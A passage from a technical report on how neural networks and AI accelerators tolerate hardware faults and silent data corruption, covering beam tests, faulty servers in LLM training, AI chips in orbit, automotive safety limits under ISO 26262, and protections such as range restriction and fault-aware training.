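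When YOLOv3 ran on the V100 with error correction switched on, 21% of silent corruptions in FP16 and 27% in FP32 changed the detected objects. These percentages exclude faults that disappeared before reaching the output, so they aren't directly comparable with the much lower rates of about 1% from many injection studies, and they don't contradict the finding that networks mask most faults. They do show that when a fault corrupts a GPU's output, the error is often serious.

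### Does error correction prevent critical corruptions?

Gnad and colleagues report how error-correcting codes (ECC) changed the results for six networks on two GPUs. They give the rate of silent corruptions with ECC as a fraction of the rate without it, and the share of silent corruptions that were critical in each case. Multiplying the two shows how the number of critical corruptions changed. The table assumes 1,000 silent corruptions without ECC.

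| Network and GPU | Critical share without ECC | Critical share with ECC | Critical corruptions without ECC | Critical corruptions with ECC | Crashes with ECC, relative to without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1, K40 | 8.0% | 61.1% | 80 | 122 | 1.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, K40 | 5.5% | 25.0% | 55 | 25 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-200, K40 | 8.0% | 15.5% | 80 | 31 | 1.5 |
| ViT-B16-224, RTX A2000 | 7.7% | 2.4% | 77 | 10 | 1.5 |
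| ViT-B16-384, RTX A2000 | 8.0% | 3.9% | 80 | 12 | 1.6 |
| ViT-L14-224, RTX A2000 | 37.3% | 10.0% | 373 | 20 | 2.4 |

For YOLOv1, ECC cut the rate of silent corruptions to about 0.2 of its former value, so about 200 would remain of every 1,000. Of those 200, 61.1%, or about 122, would be critical, compared with 80 of the original 1,000. The figure of 0.2 is rounded, but even 0.15 would leave about 92 critical corruptions. By these figures, ECC did not reduce critical corruptions. The apparent increase is probably chance, since repairing flipped bits should not give the network new ways to fail.

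The likely explanation is that ECC mostly repairs errors that YOLO would have tolerated anyway. In the matrix multiplications that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested, memory errors usually corrupted one value or one line of values, and ECC removed them. The errors that remained came from unprotected circuits and more often corrupted a whole block. Rech concludes that making these networks safer requires focusing on errors in logic.

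Gnad and colleagues go further and write that ECC cannot reduce the number of critical errors. Their table supports this only for YOLOv1. With ECC, critical corruptions fell by roughly half for Faster R-CNN and by about 60% for ResNet-200, although their share of all corruptions rose. For the three vision transformers on the newer RTX A2000, the number of critical corruptions fell by between 85% and 95%, and their share also fell.

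The difference could come from the chips, the networks or both, because the newer chip ran only vision transformers and the K40 ran none.

ECC also made crashes 10% to 140% more common. When it detects two flipped bits, which it can't repair, it stops a program that would otherwise have continued with the wrong data. If a system can restart quickly, crashing is often better than continuing with wrong data.

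### Small accelerators

The Coral chip did much better than the GPUs. The share of silent corruptions that changed the result was 0.06% and 0.11% for the two classifiers, Inception and ResNet-50. It was higher for the two object detectors, at 0.69% for MobileNet and 4.73% for MobileDet. A detector has to get each object's position right as well as its class, and Rech Junior and colleagues counted a result as critical if a detected box overlapped the correct one by less than half.

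In FIT, the difference between networks is even larger. ResNet-50 has 220 FIT of silent corruption, of which only about 0.2 are critical. MobileDet has about 710, of which about 34 are critical. Both networks were tested on the same chip with the same neutrons, so a failure rate for "the Coral" would mean little without the name of the network.

Tests of single convolutions suggest why most errors were harmless. In 91% of corrupted outputs, the wrong value differed from the correct one by exactly 1. More than half of the corruptions affected only one value, whereas most corruptions on GPUs affected several. Errors this small also rarely did harm in the simulations.

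Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, repeated the beam test with six vision transformers, using the equivalent of about 29 million years of natural exposure. (The paper gives 258 billion years, but by its own figures the unit should be hours.) Few errors changed the predicted class, and when one did, the correct class was still among the top five.

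The larger of two standard transformers, with 16 attention heads instead of eight, had 5.3 times as many silent corruptions. Each head computes its own attention scores. Making each head larger had little effect, but adding heads increased the error rate. The most reliable model used convolutions to turn the image into patches. Coelho and colleagues suggest this helps because the convolutions overlap, so neighbouring patches hold some of the same information.

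They also worked around the beam's main limitation by running separate parts of a transformer in the beam, saving the corrupted results and feeding them into the complete network afterwards. Errors were most frequent in the transformer layers, but those errors rarely changed the predicted class. In the first step, which converts the image into patches, 15% of errors changed the class in the smaller model and 20% in the larger one. Faults are unlikely to occur in that step because it needs very little computation, but every later layer depends on its result.

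The strongest physical evidence for resilience comes from an FPGA, a different kind of chip. Agiakatsikas, Foutris and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit under Neutron Irradiation*, ran ResNet-50 on one. A flipped bit in an FPGA's configuration memory can rewire part of the accelerator until the memory is reloaded. They did not repair flipped bits between runs, so the flips accumulated, and they estimate that more than one was present in every run.

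In 5,896 runs, the network gave exactly the right output 50.3% of the time. In another 49.0% of runs, the scores were wrong but the class was right, so the errors were tolerable. Only 46 runs, or 0.78%, gave the wrong class.

Such averages can hide a fault that affects many consecutive inputs. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) describes an experiment on a related chip, in which a smaller network, ResNet-20, repeatedly classified ten test images in a proton beam. Only two faults led to wrong classes without stopping the program. But during one of them, the accelerator gave the same answer for 39 inputs in a row, and none of the ten images belonged to that class. It kept working at normal speed, and the system log, a limited memory test and the power readings showed nothing unusual. A car could not have relied on the next camera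 image to correct this error.

### Defective chips in data centres

Beams can reproduce faults caused by radiation, but not those caused by badly made or worn-out circuits. Evidence on the latter comes mainly from companies with so many chips that rare defects turn up regularly. Two 2021 papers, *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* from Meta and *Cores That Don't Count* from Google, concerned ordinary processors, not AI accelerators. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites both as evidence of intermittent defects like those Meta described in 2025.

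Companies training large language models have since provided figures for AI chips. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs and attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days to silent data corruption. Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Ma and colleagues report both figures.

Meta's count amounts to one interruption every nine days, or about 290 per billion GPU-hours. An owner of one GPU would probably never notice the problem. The count is a minimum, because it includes only corruptions that interrupted the training and that engineers traced to their cause. It would not include any that only made the model slightly worse.

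### Training a language model on faulty machines

Ma and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, studied the effects of these corruptions. They obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests by computing wrong results. Some had passed the same tests earlier and become faulty after use. They paired each faulty server with a healthy one and trained identical models on both. Their software made every healthy server produce identical numbers, so any difference within a pair had to come from the faulty hardware.

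They first compared the outputs of individual parts of the model, replacing any wrong values before continuing so that errors could not build up. Error rates varied widely between servers. On Node 11, the worst, 2.9% of the values from the attention layers were wrong. On Node 6, about two in a billion were wrong, and three servers made no errors in this test. The errors came in bursts, separated by long stretches without any.

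Some individual errors were very large, but they had little effect on any one training step. Each step calculates a gradient, which determines how much to change each weight. Even in the worst case, on Node 11, the error in the gradient was 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient.

The researchers then let the errors build up. When they trained models from scratch, the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, was almost identical on faulty and healthy servers. But the weights on the faulty servers gradually diverged from those on the healthy ones, at a similar speed on most faulty servers regardless of how many errors each one made. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors only changed the course of training slightly, and that the training process itself then drove the weights apart.

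Training that follows a different path does not necessarily produce a worse model. The researchers also trained an existing model, Mistral 7B, to answer multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, the answers of models trained on most of the faulty servers differed from those of the model trained on a healthy server in up to about 6% of cases. Changing the order of the training examples on a healthy server changed 6.7% of answers. The healthy server's model scored 90.8%, and the one trained on Node 11 scored 90.6% despite that server's errors.

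The model trained on Node 6 scored zero on one set of questions but did not collapse on another. Its loss had jumped near the end of training, leaving it no time to recover. Similar jumps occurred earlier in training on other servers, and those models ended up about as accurate as the healthy one. Node 6 had made far fewer errors than Node 11 in the first test, so the number of errors was a poor guide to the harm.

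These experiments used real defects, and they support the view that networks usually tolerate hardware errors. But one of the 15 servers ruined a model, which is a reason not to rely on that tolerance. The sample is small, and each model trained on a single faulty server, whereas in a large training run one server's errors would mix with the correct results of thousands of others.

Measuring the errors also changed how often they occurred. Node 14 rarely produced an error when the researchers checked every part of the model, but it produced one in every training step when they checked only once per step. They think the constant checking left the chips less busy, and this defect appeared mainly under heavy load. A test that slows a machine down may therefore miss such faults.

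Later studies injected errors to find out which ones do lasting harm. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, tested Llama-type models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. They saw the same kinds of damage as Ma and colleagues, including short jumps in the loss and permanent drift in the weights, as well as NaN values spreading through the model. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that the largest immediate error is not always the most harmful, since some errors fade as training continues while others bias later updates and leave permanent damage.

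All of this concerns training. When a finished model answers questions, a wrong value in one calculation can't alter its weights, so damage has less chance to build up. But a defective chip would keep making mistakes for every user it serves. The studies of language-model inference described earlier, such as the one by Huang, Di and Li, injected errors through software. One of the few physical measurements comes from a Google project to put its AI chips in space.

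### AI chips in orbit

Several companies want to run AI in orbit, where solar power is almost continuous. An NVIDIA H100 GPU has already trained a small language model there, according to *Space-CIM* (2026). NVIDIA and SpaceX plan to launch a 72-GPU system in 2027 (Udinmwen, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth*, 2026). Chips made to withstand radiation exist, but *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules them out for this purpose because they are expensive, slower and several generations behind. The companies would therefore have to use ordinary chips, and *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) calls their reliability in space uncertain.

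In orbit, single particles of radiation can flip bits in a chip, as they do on the ground, and the accumulated dose can slowly damage its circuits. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) tested both effects on Google's Trillium TPU, a data-centre accelerator. They put a complete server in a proton beam and ran memory tests, arithmetic tests and a transformer model. They expected a well-shielded chip in orbit to receive a dose of about 150 rads a year, or 750 in a five-year mission.

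The accumulated dose was not a serious problem. The chip's memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rads, well above the 750 it would need to survive, and everything else still worked at 15,000. Flipped bits were a bigger concern. The next table converts the measured rates into expected events per year in orbit.

| Event | Average dose per event | Expected events per year |
|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption in a TPU | About 17 rads | 9 |
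| Memory error that ECC detects but can't repair | 44 rads | 3 |
| Crash of a TPU | 5,000 rads | 0.03 |
| Crash caused by the host's processor | 450 rads | 0.3 |
| Crash caused by the host's memory | 400 rads | 0.4 |

Silent corruption was the TPU's most common problem, whereas crashes were the most common in the GPU tests. The corruption came mainly from the TPU's logic and on-chip memory. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a chip running the model once a second would produce about one corrupted result in 3 million, a rate they consider probably acceptable for inference. They don't say how many of these corruptions would noticeably change an answer, but the rate of critical corruption should be lower.

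They are more cautious about training, and a rough calculation shows why. At nine corruptions per chip per year, a group of 1,000 chips would have about one every hour. If 16,000 such chips trained a model in orbit for 54 days, as Meta's GPUs did on the ground, they would have about 21,000 silent corruptions. That is far more than the six Meta counted, though the two numbers aren't directly comparable because Meta included only corruptions that stopped the training.

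A proton beam also leaves out the heavier particles in cosmic rays, which can deposit more charge in a chip, so the true rate in orbit may be different. Google can now measure that rate with a satellite carrying four TPUs, which it launched on 1 October 2026 partly to test how radiation affects them (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). If those chips are as sensitive as the one in the beam, run constantly and have similar shielding, together they should produce about three silent corruptions a month.

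## Whether the remaining failures are rare enough for safety

The fifth premise of the argument from redundancy is that the remaining wrong predictions are rare enough for the application. Even if only a small fraction of faults change a network's output, those faults may still be too frequent. For a car's steering or brakes, the usual limit is ten failures per billion hours.

### What the standards require

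That limit comes from ISO 26262, the main international safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles. The standard has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. The level depends on how bad the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily a driver could prevent the harm. New Electronics gives a chip that controls the steering as a likely example of ASIL D.

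The table gives the targets for random hardware failures at the upper three levels. The failure rates are from *In Compliance Magazine*, and the coverage for latent faults is from *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5*.

| Level | Failure rate | Coverage of single-point faults | Coverage of latent faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | Below 100 FIT | At least 90% | At least 60% |
| ASIL C | Below 100 FIT | At least 97% | At least 80% |
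| ASIL D | Below 10 FIT | At least 99% | At least 90% |

The failure rate counts only hardware failures that violate a safety goal, such as "the car must not accelerate without a command". The standard also allows other methods of showing that a design is safe enough, so the 10 FIT figure is not absolute.

A single-point fault violates a safety goal on its own because nothing catches it. Verification Academy's *Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs* describes coverage as the percentage of possible single defects that the chip can tolerate, weighted by how likely each one is. If faults strike the safety-related parts of a chip 1,000 times per billion hours, no more than 10 of them violate a safety goal at 99% coverage. At 5,000 faults in the same period, 50 violate a safety goal, so the chip meets the coverage target but exceeds the 10 FIT limit.

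A latent fault does no harm until a second fault occurs. If the circuit that checks a memory's error-correcting code breaks, the memory works normally until a bit flips, and then nothing repairs the flip. Designers therefore have to show that the car would detect or withstand most faults in its safety mechanisms.

ISO 26262 first appeared in 2011, before neural networks were common in cars. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers both random hardware errors in AI components and mistakes that a network makes on working hardware. It is a publicly available specification, which is more provisional than a full international standard, and it doesn't go into detail about particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO marked it "to be revised" on 10 February 2026.

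The limit is stricter in aviation, where a failure that would probably destroy a large airliner must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or 1 FIT. Aviation guidance on machine learning is still incomplete. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a concept paper on systems that assist a human or work in a team with one, but it left more autonomous systems for later.

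### From bit flips to a failure rate

A memory's failure rate is the raw fault rate times the memory's size times the chance that a fault changes the output. In 2017, Li and colleagues did this calculation for the accelerator Eyeriss, using a raw rate of 20.49 flips per megabit per billion hours. A flip in its shared buffer of 6.125 megabits changed ConvNet's prediction 69.7% of the time and AlexNet's 0.16% of the time, so the failure rates are

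ConvNet: 20.49 × 6.125 × 0.697 = 87.5 FIT

AlexNet: 20.49 × 6.125 × 0.0016 = 0.2 FIT

The chip and the radiation are the same in both cases, so the failure rates differ by a factor of more than 400 only because AlexNet masks far more of the errors.

The next table adds the small buffers beside the arithmetic units. All figures are in FIT and assume 16-bit fixed-point numbers.

| Buffer | ConvNet | AlexNet | CaffeNet | NiN |
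|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared buffer | 87.47 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Weight buffers | 62.74 | 3.00 | 2.71 | 3.90 |
| Image registers | 3.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Partial-sum registers | 2.82 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Total | 156.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

The arithmetic units add very little: 0.84 FIT for ConvNet and less than 0.01 for each of the others.

The paper gives the size of each weight buffer as 3.52 kilobytes, but the unit should probably be kilobits, and the published failure rates are probably right. Those rates match a size of 3.52 kilobits, and the rates for the two kinds of register also match only in kilobits. In kilobits, the weight buffers together are smaller than the shared buffer, as they were in the original Eyeriss. If the size were in kilobytes, the weight buffers of the 1,344 arithmetic units would hold about 4.6 megabytes, six times as much as the shared buffer.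 AlexNet's failure rate from them would then be 24 FIT instead of 3, and all three larger networks would exceed 10 FIT.

The rates are still rough. Li and colleagues projected the raw fault rate from measurements on an older generation of chips, after correcting a mistake in the source. To represent a newer chip, they modeled a larger Eyeriss with eight times as many arithmetic units and a shared buffer eight times as large. Some of the smallest rates are based on very few wrong predictions. With 3,000 injected faults per buffer, AlexNet's 0.16% is about five wrong predictions, and NiN's rate for the same buffer is based on one. The totals for the larger networks are more reliable because they come mostly from the weight buffers, where AlexNet made about 95 wrong predictions.

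The assumption that the percentages apply to the whole memory all the time makes the rates too high. They apply only to faults that hit data the network goes on to use, and a flip in an idle part of the buffer has no effect.

### Orders of magnitude above the limit?

In Li and colleagues' figures for Eyeriss without protection, only ConvNet exceeds the safety limit of 10 FIT. Its 157 FIT is about 16 times the limit, or one order of magnitude, although they concluded that Eyeriss can exceed the standard "by orders of magnitude".

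They argue that the gap is larger because the 10 FIT limit applies to the entire chip, and the accelerator is only a small part of it, so its share of the limit must also be small. If that share were 1 FIT (a figure chosen only for illustration), ConvNet would exceed it by a factor of 157 and the larger networks by a factor of three or four. "Orders of magnitude" would then be fair for ConvNet, but that network is too small for a carmaker to rely on it to recognise a truck. For the other three networks, the evidence supports a weaker claim, that an unprotected accelerator could use up a large part of the chip's limit or exceed its own share.

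The choice of number format can raise the total failure rate. In tests on the three larger networks, Li and colleagues put the unprotected accelerator at 2.63 FIT with FP16 and 8.55 FIT with FP32. The FP32 figure would leave little of the allowed rate for the rest of the chip. Li and colleagues were more cautious in their 2025 retrospective than in the original paper, writing that the rates "exceeded those suggested by safety standards" without saying by how much.

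The coverage target may be harder to meet than the failure-rate target. The sizes and raw rate above imply about 235 flips per billion hours across all the buffers. For AlexNet, 3.2 of these, or 1.4%, change the prediction. If every wrong prediction violated a safety goal, AlexNet's masking alone would provide 98.6% coverage, just short of the 99% that ASIL D requires. CaffeNet would reach 98.8% and NiN 98.3%, while ConvNet would mask only about a third of the flips. So even networks that mask nearly all faults and stay below 10 FIT might still need protection.

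These figures cover only part of the hardware. The neutron-beam tests on Google's Coral, which covered a complete chip, also gave results on both sides of the limit, with about 0.2 FIT of critical corruption for one network and 34 FIT for another.

Showing by measurement that a rate is below 10 FIT takes a very long test. Saxena (2021), in slides from NVIDIA, describes beam experiments equivalent to 2,000 years of natural exposure, including a set-up with no silent corruptions. Two thousand years is 17.5 million hours. If a chip makes no errors in that time, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 170 FIT. The same confidence for 10 FIT would take about 34,000 error-free years.

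### When a wrong prediction causes harm

A wrong prediction doesn't necessarily violate a safety goal, so the calculation must also include the chance that it leads to a dangerous situation. If that happened one time in 20 (another invented figure), ConvNet's 157 FIT would fall to about 8. The real chance depends on the rest of the car and the traffic around it, so researchers estimate it by running complete driving systems in simulators.

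The best-known experiment of this kind used a tool called DriveFI. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. They defined a car's safety margin as

safety margin = distance to the nearest obstacle − distance needed to stop

The car is safe while the margin is above zero, both ahead and to the sides. In the simulations, a hazard occurred if the car came within a metre of an obstacle ahead or drifted more than 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane.

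They first injected 2,400 random faults, one per run, into the GPU running NVIDIA's software on three simulated motorway drives. Each fault flipped one or two bits in the result of an instruction. They assumed error-correcting codes protected the memory. Only 1.9% of the faults changed the commands to the throttle, brakes or steering without crashing the software, and none led to a hazard.

Jha and colleagues give several reasons for this:

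- The software soon calculates everything again from new sensor data, often before a wrong value can reach the wheels.
- It combines the camera with other sensors and tracks objects over time, so a truck does not vanish because the network missed it in one image.
- A controller smooths the commands to prevent sudden changes.
- At most moments, the car has enough space around it to absorb a small mistake.

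The effect of an error depends heavily on how long it lasts. Their simulated car received new sensor data 7.5 times a second. Suppose a fault makes the car accelerate by an extra 2 metres per second squared. After one frame, the car is about 0.3 metres per second faster and less than 2 centimetres further along the road. After 30 frames, or four seconds, it is 8 metres per second faster and 16 metres further along, because the extra distance grows with the square of the time.

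Finding no hazards in 2,400 runs is good evidence of resilience, but it can't show that a car meets the 10 FIT limit. The result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about one hazard per 800 faults. If the unprotected parts of a car's processor suffered 10,000 faults per billion hours, that rate would mean 12.5 FIT. The experiment also corrupted the result of only one instruction at a time, so it did not include scheduler faults that ruin a whole block of results. *Deep Learning Accelerator in Loop Reliability Evaluation for Autonomous Driving* (2023) proposes a more realistic set-up, in which the network runs on the accelerator's actual design with faults added, while a simulator models the road. The design runs on an FPGA because simulating the circuits in software would be far too slow.

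Crashes and hangs were more common than silent corruptions, at 7.35% of the faults. Jha and colleagues expect a backup system to take over in such cases. That is reasonable, but at the motorway speed in one of their examples, a car travels 33.5 metres for every second the takeover lasts. The backup must also be working, which is why the standard has a separate target for latent faults.

### Finding the dangerous moments

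Random tests rarely hit the few moments when a car has almost no safety margin. Jha and colleagues built a statistical model of Baidu's software to predict which single errors would use up that margin. They considered 41 kinds of error, such as full throttle or a missing pedestrian, at each of 2,400 moments in three urban drives. Simulating all the combinations for one drive would have taken 615 days. In less than four hours, the model predicted that 561 errors would be dangerous, and 460 of these caused a hazard in the simulator. Nearly all the hazards were collisions with a pedestrian.

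The dangerous errors occurred in 68 of the 7,200 moments, or about 1%. These included moments when the software first detected a pedestrian, when the car began to brake, and when it was on a bend with no car ahead to follow. One drive had no dangerous moments because the other vehicles were in a different lane.

This experiment shows that a single brief error can cause a collision, but it provides little evidence of how often a particle would cause one. The researchers wrote the worst values directly into the software's outputs. A real fault would have to produce such a value, survive all the masking inside the network and occur at the wrong moment.

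The hazard rate depends on where errors are injected. In an earlier study, *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) injected errors directly into the inputs of openpilot, a driver-assistance system, and about 36% of the errors that took effect led to hazards. That figure measures how well the controller handles bad data, whereas the 2,400 GPU tests also include faults that never produce bad data. In the study's tests of adaptive cruise control, faulty vision data alone caused no hazards, because the system relied mainly on radar to follow the car ahead. When both sensors were faulty, hazards did occur, mainly because of the radar errors. A second sensor therefore helps only if it is working and the software uses it.

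### Errors that last

The next camera image corrects an error only if the fault has gone by then. Jha and colleagues tested longer errors by overwriting an output of the driving software for 10 to 100 frames in a row. In one run with 30 frames of wrong throttle commands, the car sped up and then braked to compensate. But throttle errors lasting 20 to 30 frames, roughly three to four seconds, caused hazards when the car had too little time left to stop. In the GPU tests, even a single passing fault could make the software misclassify an object for up to eight frames, though the software always recovered.

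A flipped weight can last much longer, until something reloads it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, flipped two bits at a time in the weights of openpilot's network and let it drive a simulated car for up to a minute. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| Bits flipped | Flipped at a random time | Flipped at a dangerous moment |
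|---|---|---|
| Random bits | 0% | 0% |
| Bits chosen to do the most harm | 80.5% | 85.5% |

Choosing when the error occurred made little difference to the number of collisions. A brief error has to coincide with a dangerous situation, but a lasting error can still be present when one arises, or can create one. With the chosen bits, a collision occurred after an average of five to seven seconds.

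Zhao and colleagues flipped only sign bits in the random-bit runs that gave zeros, while the search for harmful bits also included the more dangerous exponent bits. The comparison therefore exaggerates the difference between random and chosen locations, and it doesn't show what a truly random flip would do.

The high collision rates aren't what ordinary radiation would cause either. The researchers chose double flips because standard error-correcting codes can't repair two flips in the same word of memory, though they can repair two in different words. But the codes detect two flips in the same word, so a car with this protection could stop using the network before steering into another lane. Openpilot also requires a driver to supervise it, though the driver would have only about three seconds to react to flips chosen to affect the steering.

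Reloading the weights doesn't remove a permanent defect in the chip. A controller that smooths its commands over time will gradually follow a wrong value that persists. A different sensor can still help, provided its data doesn't pass through the same chip.

New images can also correct errors only if they arrive. Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, report tests in which a real embedded computer drove a simulated car while some camera frames went missing. When the share of lost frames rose from 1% to 10%, the car's success rate fell from 99.6% to 94.2% when following another vehicle, but from 97.1% to 54.6% when overtaking. Overtaking depends more on up-to-date information about other cars, so the severity of a fault can depend on the manoeuvre.

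### Faults outside the network

A car can also fail while its neural network works correctly. After the network recognises the objects on the road, other programs plan a path and turn it into commands. Wan, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *VAP*, injected faults into each stage of Autoware, an open-source driving system. An error in the program that follows the planned path changed the final output 20.3% of the time. For the last two programs, which filter the commands and pass them on, the figures were 70.8% and 80.2%. The stages that process sensor data were much more tolerant of errors.

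Yuan and Kurdahi flipped one, three or five bits in a driving system and found the same order, with flips in perception doing the least harm, those in planning more, and those in the controller the most. A wrong steering command acts directly on the wheels, while a wrong pixel or activation is only one value among millions.

Drones show a similar pattern. A wrong value may cause a detour instead of a crash, and a longer flight matters because a drone's battery is small. *MAVFI* (2021) therefore measures flight time as well as the share of missions that succeed. In tests by Wan and colleagues, faults in the stages that process sensor data made at most 3.6% of missions fail, and faults in planning and control were on average more than twice as harmful.

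These percentages measure the harm a fault does once it occurs, but not how often faults occur in each stage. In Autoware, recognising objects in camera images takes 42.2 milliseconds, while each of the control programs takes less than 0.1. If all the stages ran on equally vulnerable hardware, a passing fault would be over 400 times as likely to occur during image recognition as during a control program. Image recognition would then cause more wrong outputs than the most fragile control program if just 0.2% of its faults reached the final output. A tolerant network can therefore be the car's largest source of failures because it does most of the computing.

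## Protections and what they cost

Networks tolerate small errors much better than large ones, so the protections with the least overhead shrink large errors and rely on the network to tolerate what remains. Running two or three copies of everything covers more kinds of fault, but few cars or satellites have the space and power for it. Most other methods have less overhead because they don't cover some kinds of fault.

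### Keeping values in their normal range

Range restriction works in three steps:

1. Before deployment, engineers run the fault-free network on representative inputs and record the smallest and largest activation in each layer.
2. They widen each range by a margin, so that an unusual but correct input doesn't set off the check.
3. In use, the system compares the activations with their layer's range. It either flags a value outside the range, so that it can repeat the calculation, or clips the value to the nearest limit and carries on.

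Suppose a layer's activations normally run from 0 to 20, and a 10% margin raises the upper limit to 22. A flipped exponent bit turns an activation of 2 into 4,000. Clipping replaces the 4,000 with 22, reducing the error from 3,998 to 20. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a weight of 0.05, its sum is off by 1 instead of about 200. A fault that turns the 2 into 18 stays within the range, so the check does not detect it.

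In 2017, Li and colleagues tested a detector that flags such values, using a 10% margin. The main processor checks one layer's results while the accelerator calculates the next, which keeps the delay small. The researchers injected 180,000 faults into AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN, using four number formats that can represent a wide range of values. On average, the detector caught 92.5% of the faults that would have changed a prediction.

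The detector also flagged some harmless faults, and these false alarms equaled about a tenth of all the faults injected, though the paper's introduction implies only 2%. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of faults change a prediction. Then 1,000 faults would set off about 116 alarms, only 18 or 19 of them for faults that change a prediction. This is acceptable as long as faults are rare, because the system then seldom has to repeat a calculation.

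The detector helped FP32 more than FP16, which the average recall doesn't show. It cut the accelerator's estimated failure rate from 8.55 to 0.35 FIT in FP32, but only from 2.63 to 0.79 FIT in FP16, making FP32 the safer of the two formats. This is probably because a wider format produces larger errors, which are easier to recognise. Li and colleagues left out ConvNet and the two narrow fixed-point formats because harmful errors in them don't stand out enough. Range restriction adds less to an 8-bit integer format, which already limits values in much the same way.

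The same group later developed Ranger, which clips values instead of flagging them, so the system doesn't have to repeat anything. Li and colleagues' 2025 retrospective reports that Ranger made eight networks 3 to 50 times more resilient, with no loss of accuracy and a negligible slowdown. It explains that clipping turns critical errors into ones the network can tolerate on its own. This is good evidence that a network's own redundancy becomes useful once something else limits the size of the errors.

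Gnad and colleagues tested clipping on GPUs in a neutron beam. They limited the output of each max pooling layer in the object detector YOLOv1 to 10 times its normal maximum, and used a limit of 1.3 times the normal maximum in two vision transformers. With clipping, 14.1% of YOLOv1's silent corruptions were critical, compared with 61.1% with only error-correcting memory. The critical share for the transformer SwinV2 fell to 4.8%. These figures are shares of all silent corruptions, so they don't give the number of critical corruptions per hour.

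In the other transformer, EVA2, none of the silent corruptions were critical with clipping, compared with 37.2% without it. But the beam produced so few errors that the true share with clipping could be as high as 31%. That limit suggests the clipped version had only about ten silent corruptions. The benefit of clipping could therefore be large or very small.

Clipping doesn't help when the wrong value falls within the layer's normal range. About half of the wrong values in the GPU simulations by Tung and colleagues were zeros, which almost any layer's range includes. A fault that sends correct numbers to the wrong place also passes the range check. NaN values need a separate test because any greater-than or less-than comparison with a NaN is false, so a simple range check may let them through.

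### Designing and training a network for faults

Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training*, built the limits into the network itself. Their DieHardNet is a version of the image classifier ResNet44 with four changes:

- ReLU6 replaces ReLU. It works the same way but never returns more than 6.
- The activation function comes before batch normalisation instead of after it, so outliers are already capped when the network learns how to normalise.
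- A filter removes NaN values.
- Fault-aware training corrupts some activations while the network learns, so that it finds weights that cope with errors.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each version lost when the researchers corrupted the outputs of its layers. This test produced no NaN values, so it leaves out the filter.

| Version | Loss with 10 classes | Loss with 100 classes |
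|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet44 | 18.2 | 16.4 |
| ReLU6 | 10.6 | 13.6 |
| ReLU6 and fault-aware training | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| ReLU6 and new layer order | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| All three | 5.9 | 7.5 |

Capping the activations accounts for about 60% of the total improvement with 10 classes and about a third with 100. Fault-aware training adds less, and training on single wrong values did not make the network more reliable. Training on whole blocks of wrong values worked as well as training on a mixture of patterns. The researchers corrupted only three-quarters of the training images, because the network failed to learn when they corrupted all of them.

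A more realistic test corrupted the results of individual GPU instructions. With 10 classes, the share of faults that changed the prediction fell from 10.65% to 0.10%, a 106-fold improvement. The exact factor is unreliable, because 0.10% of 2,000 injections is only two wrong predictions. With 100 classes, the improvement was about sixfold.

The gains were even smaller in a neutron beam. The rate of critical corruptions fell by a factor of 3.5 on an older GPU, and on a newer one by a factor of 1.2 without error-correcting memory and 2.7 with it. The injections had corrupted only the results of floating-point instructions, while neutrons also hit memory and control circuits, which probably explains much of the gap.

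DieHardNet runs as fast as the standard network, but training takes up to 30% longer. Its accuracy without faults was 91.31% with 10 classes, compared with 92.23% for the original. On the newer GPU without error-correcting memory, tolerable corruptions also rose by about a third, because the NaN filter uses more of the chip's registers. Engineers who want to apply fault-aware training to a network they have already trained and validated also have to train and validate it again, as *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) points out.

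### Spreading out large activations

Rotated Robustness, the defence Liu and Chen designed for language models, needs no retraining. It shrinks the large activations that magnify errors in the weights. Suppose four activations are 6, 0, 0 and 0. A rotation turns them into 3, 3, 3 and 3, and a matching rotation of the weights keeps the correct sum unchanged. An error of 0.1 in one weight now changes the sum by at most 0.3, instead of 0.6. Spreading the 6 over 1,024 positions would reduce each activation to about 0.19.

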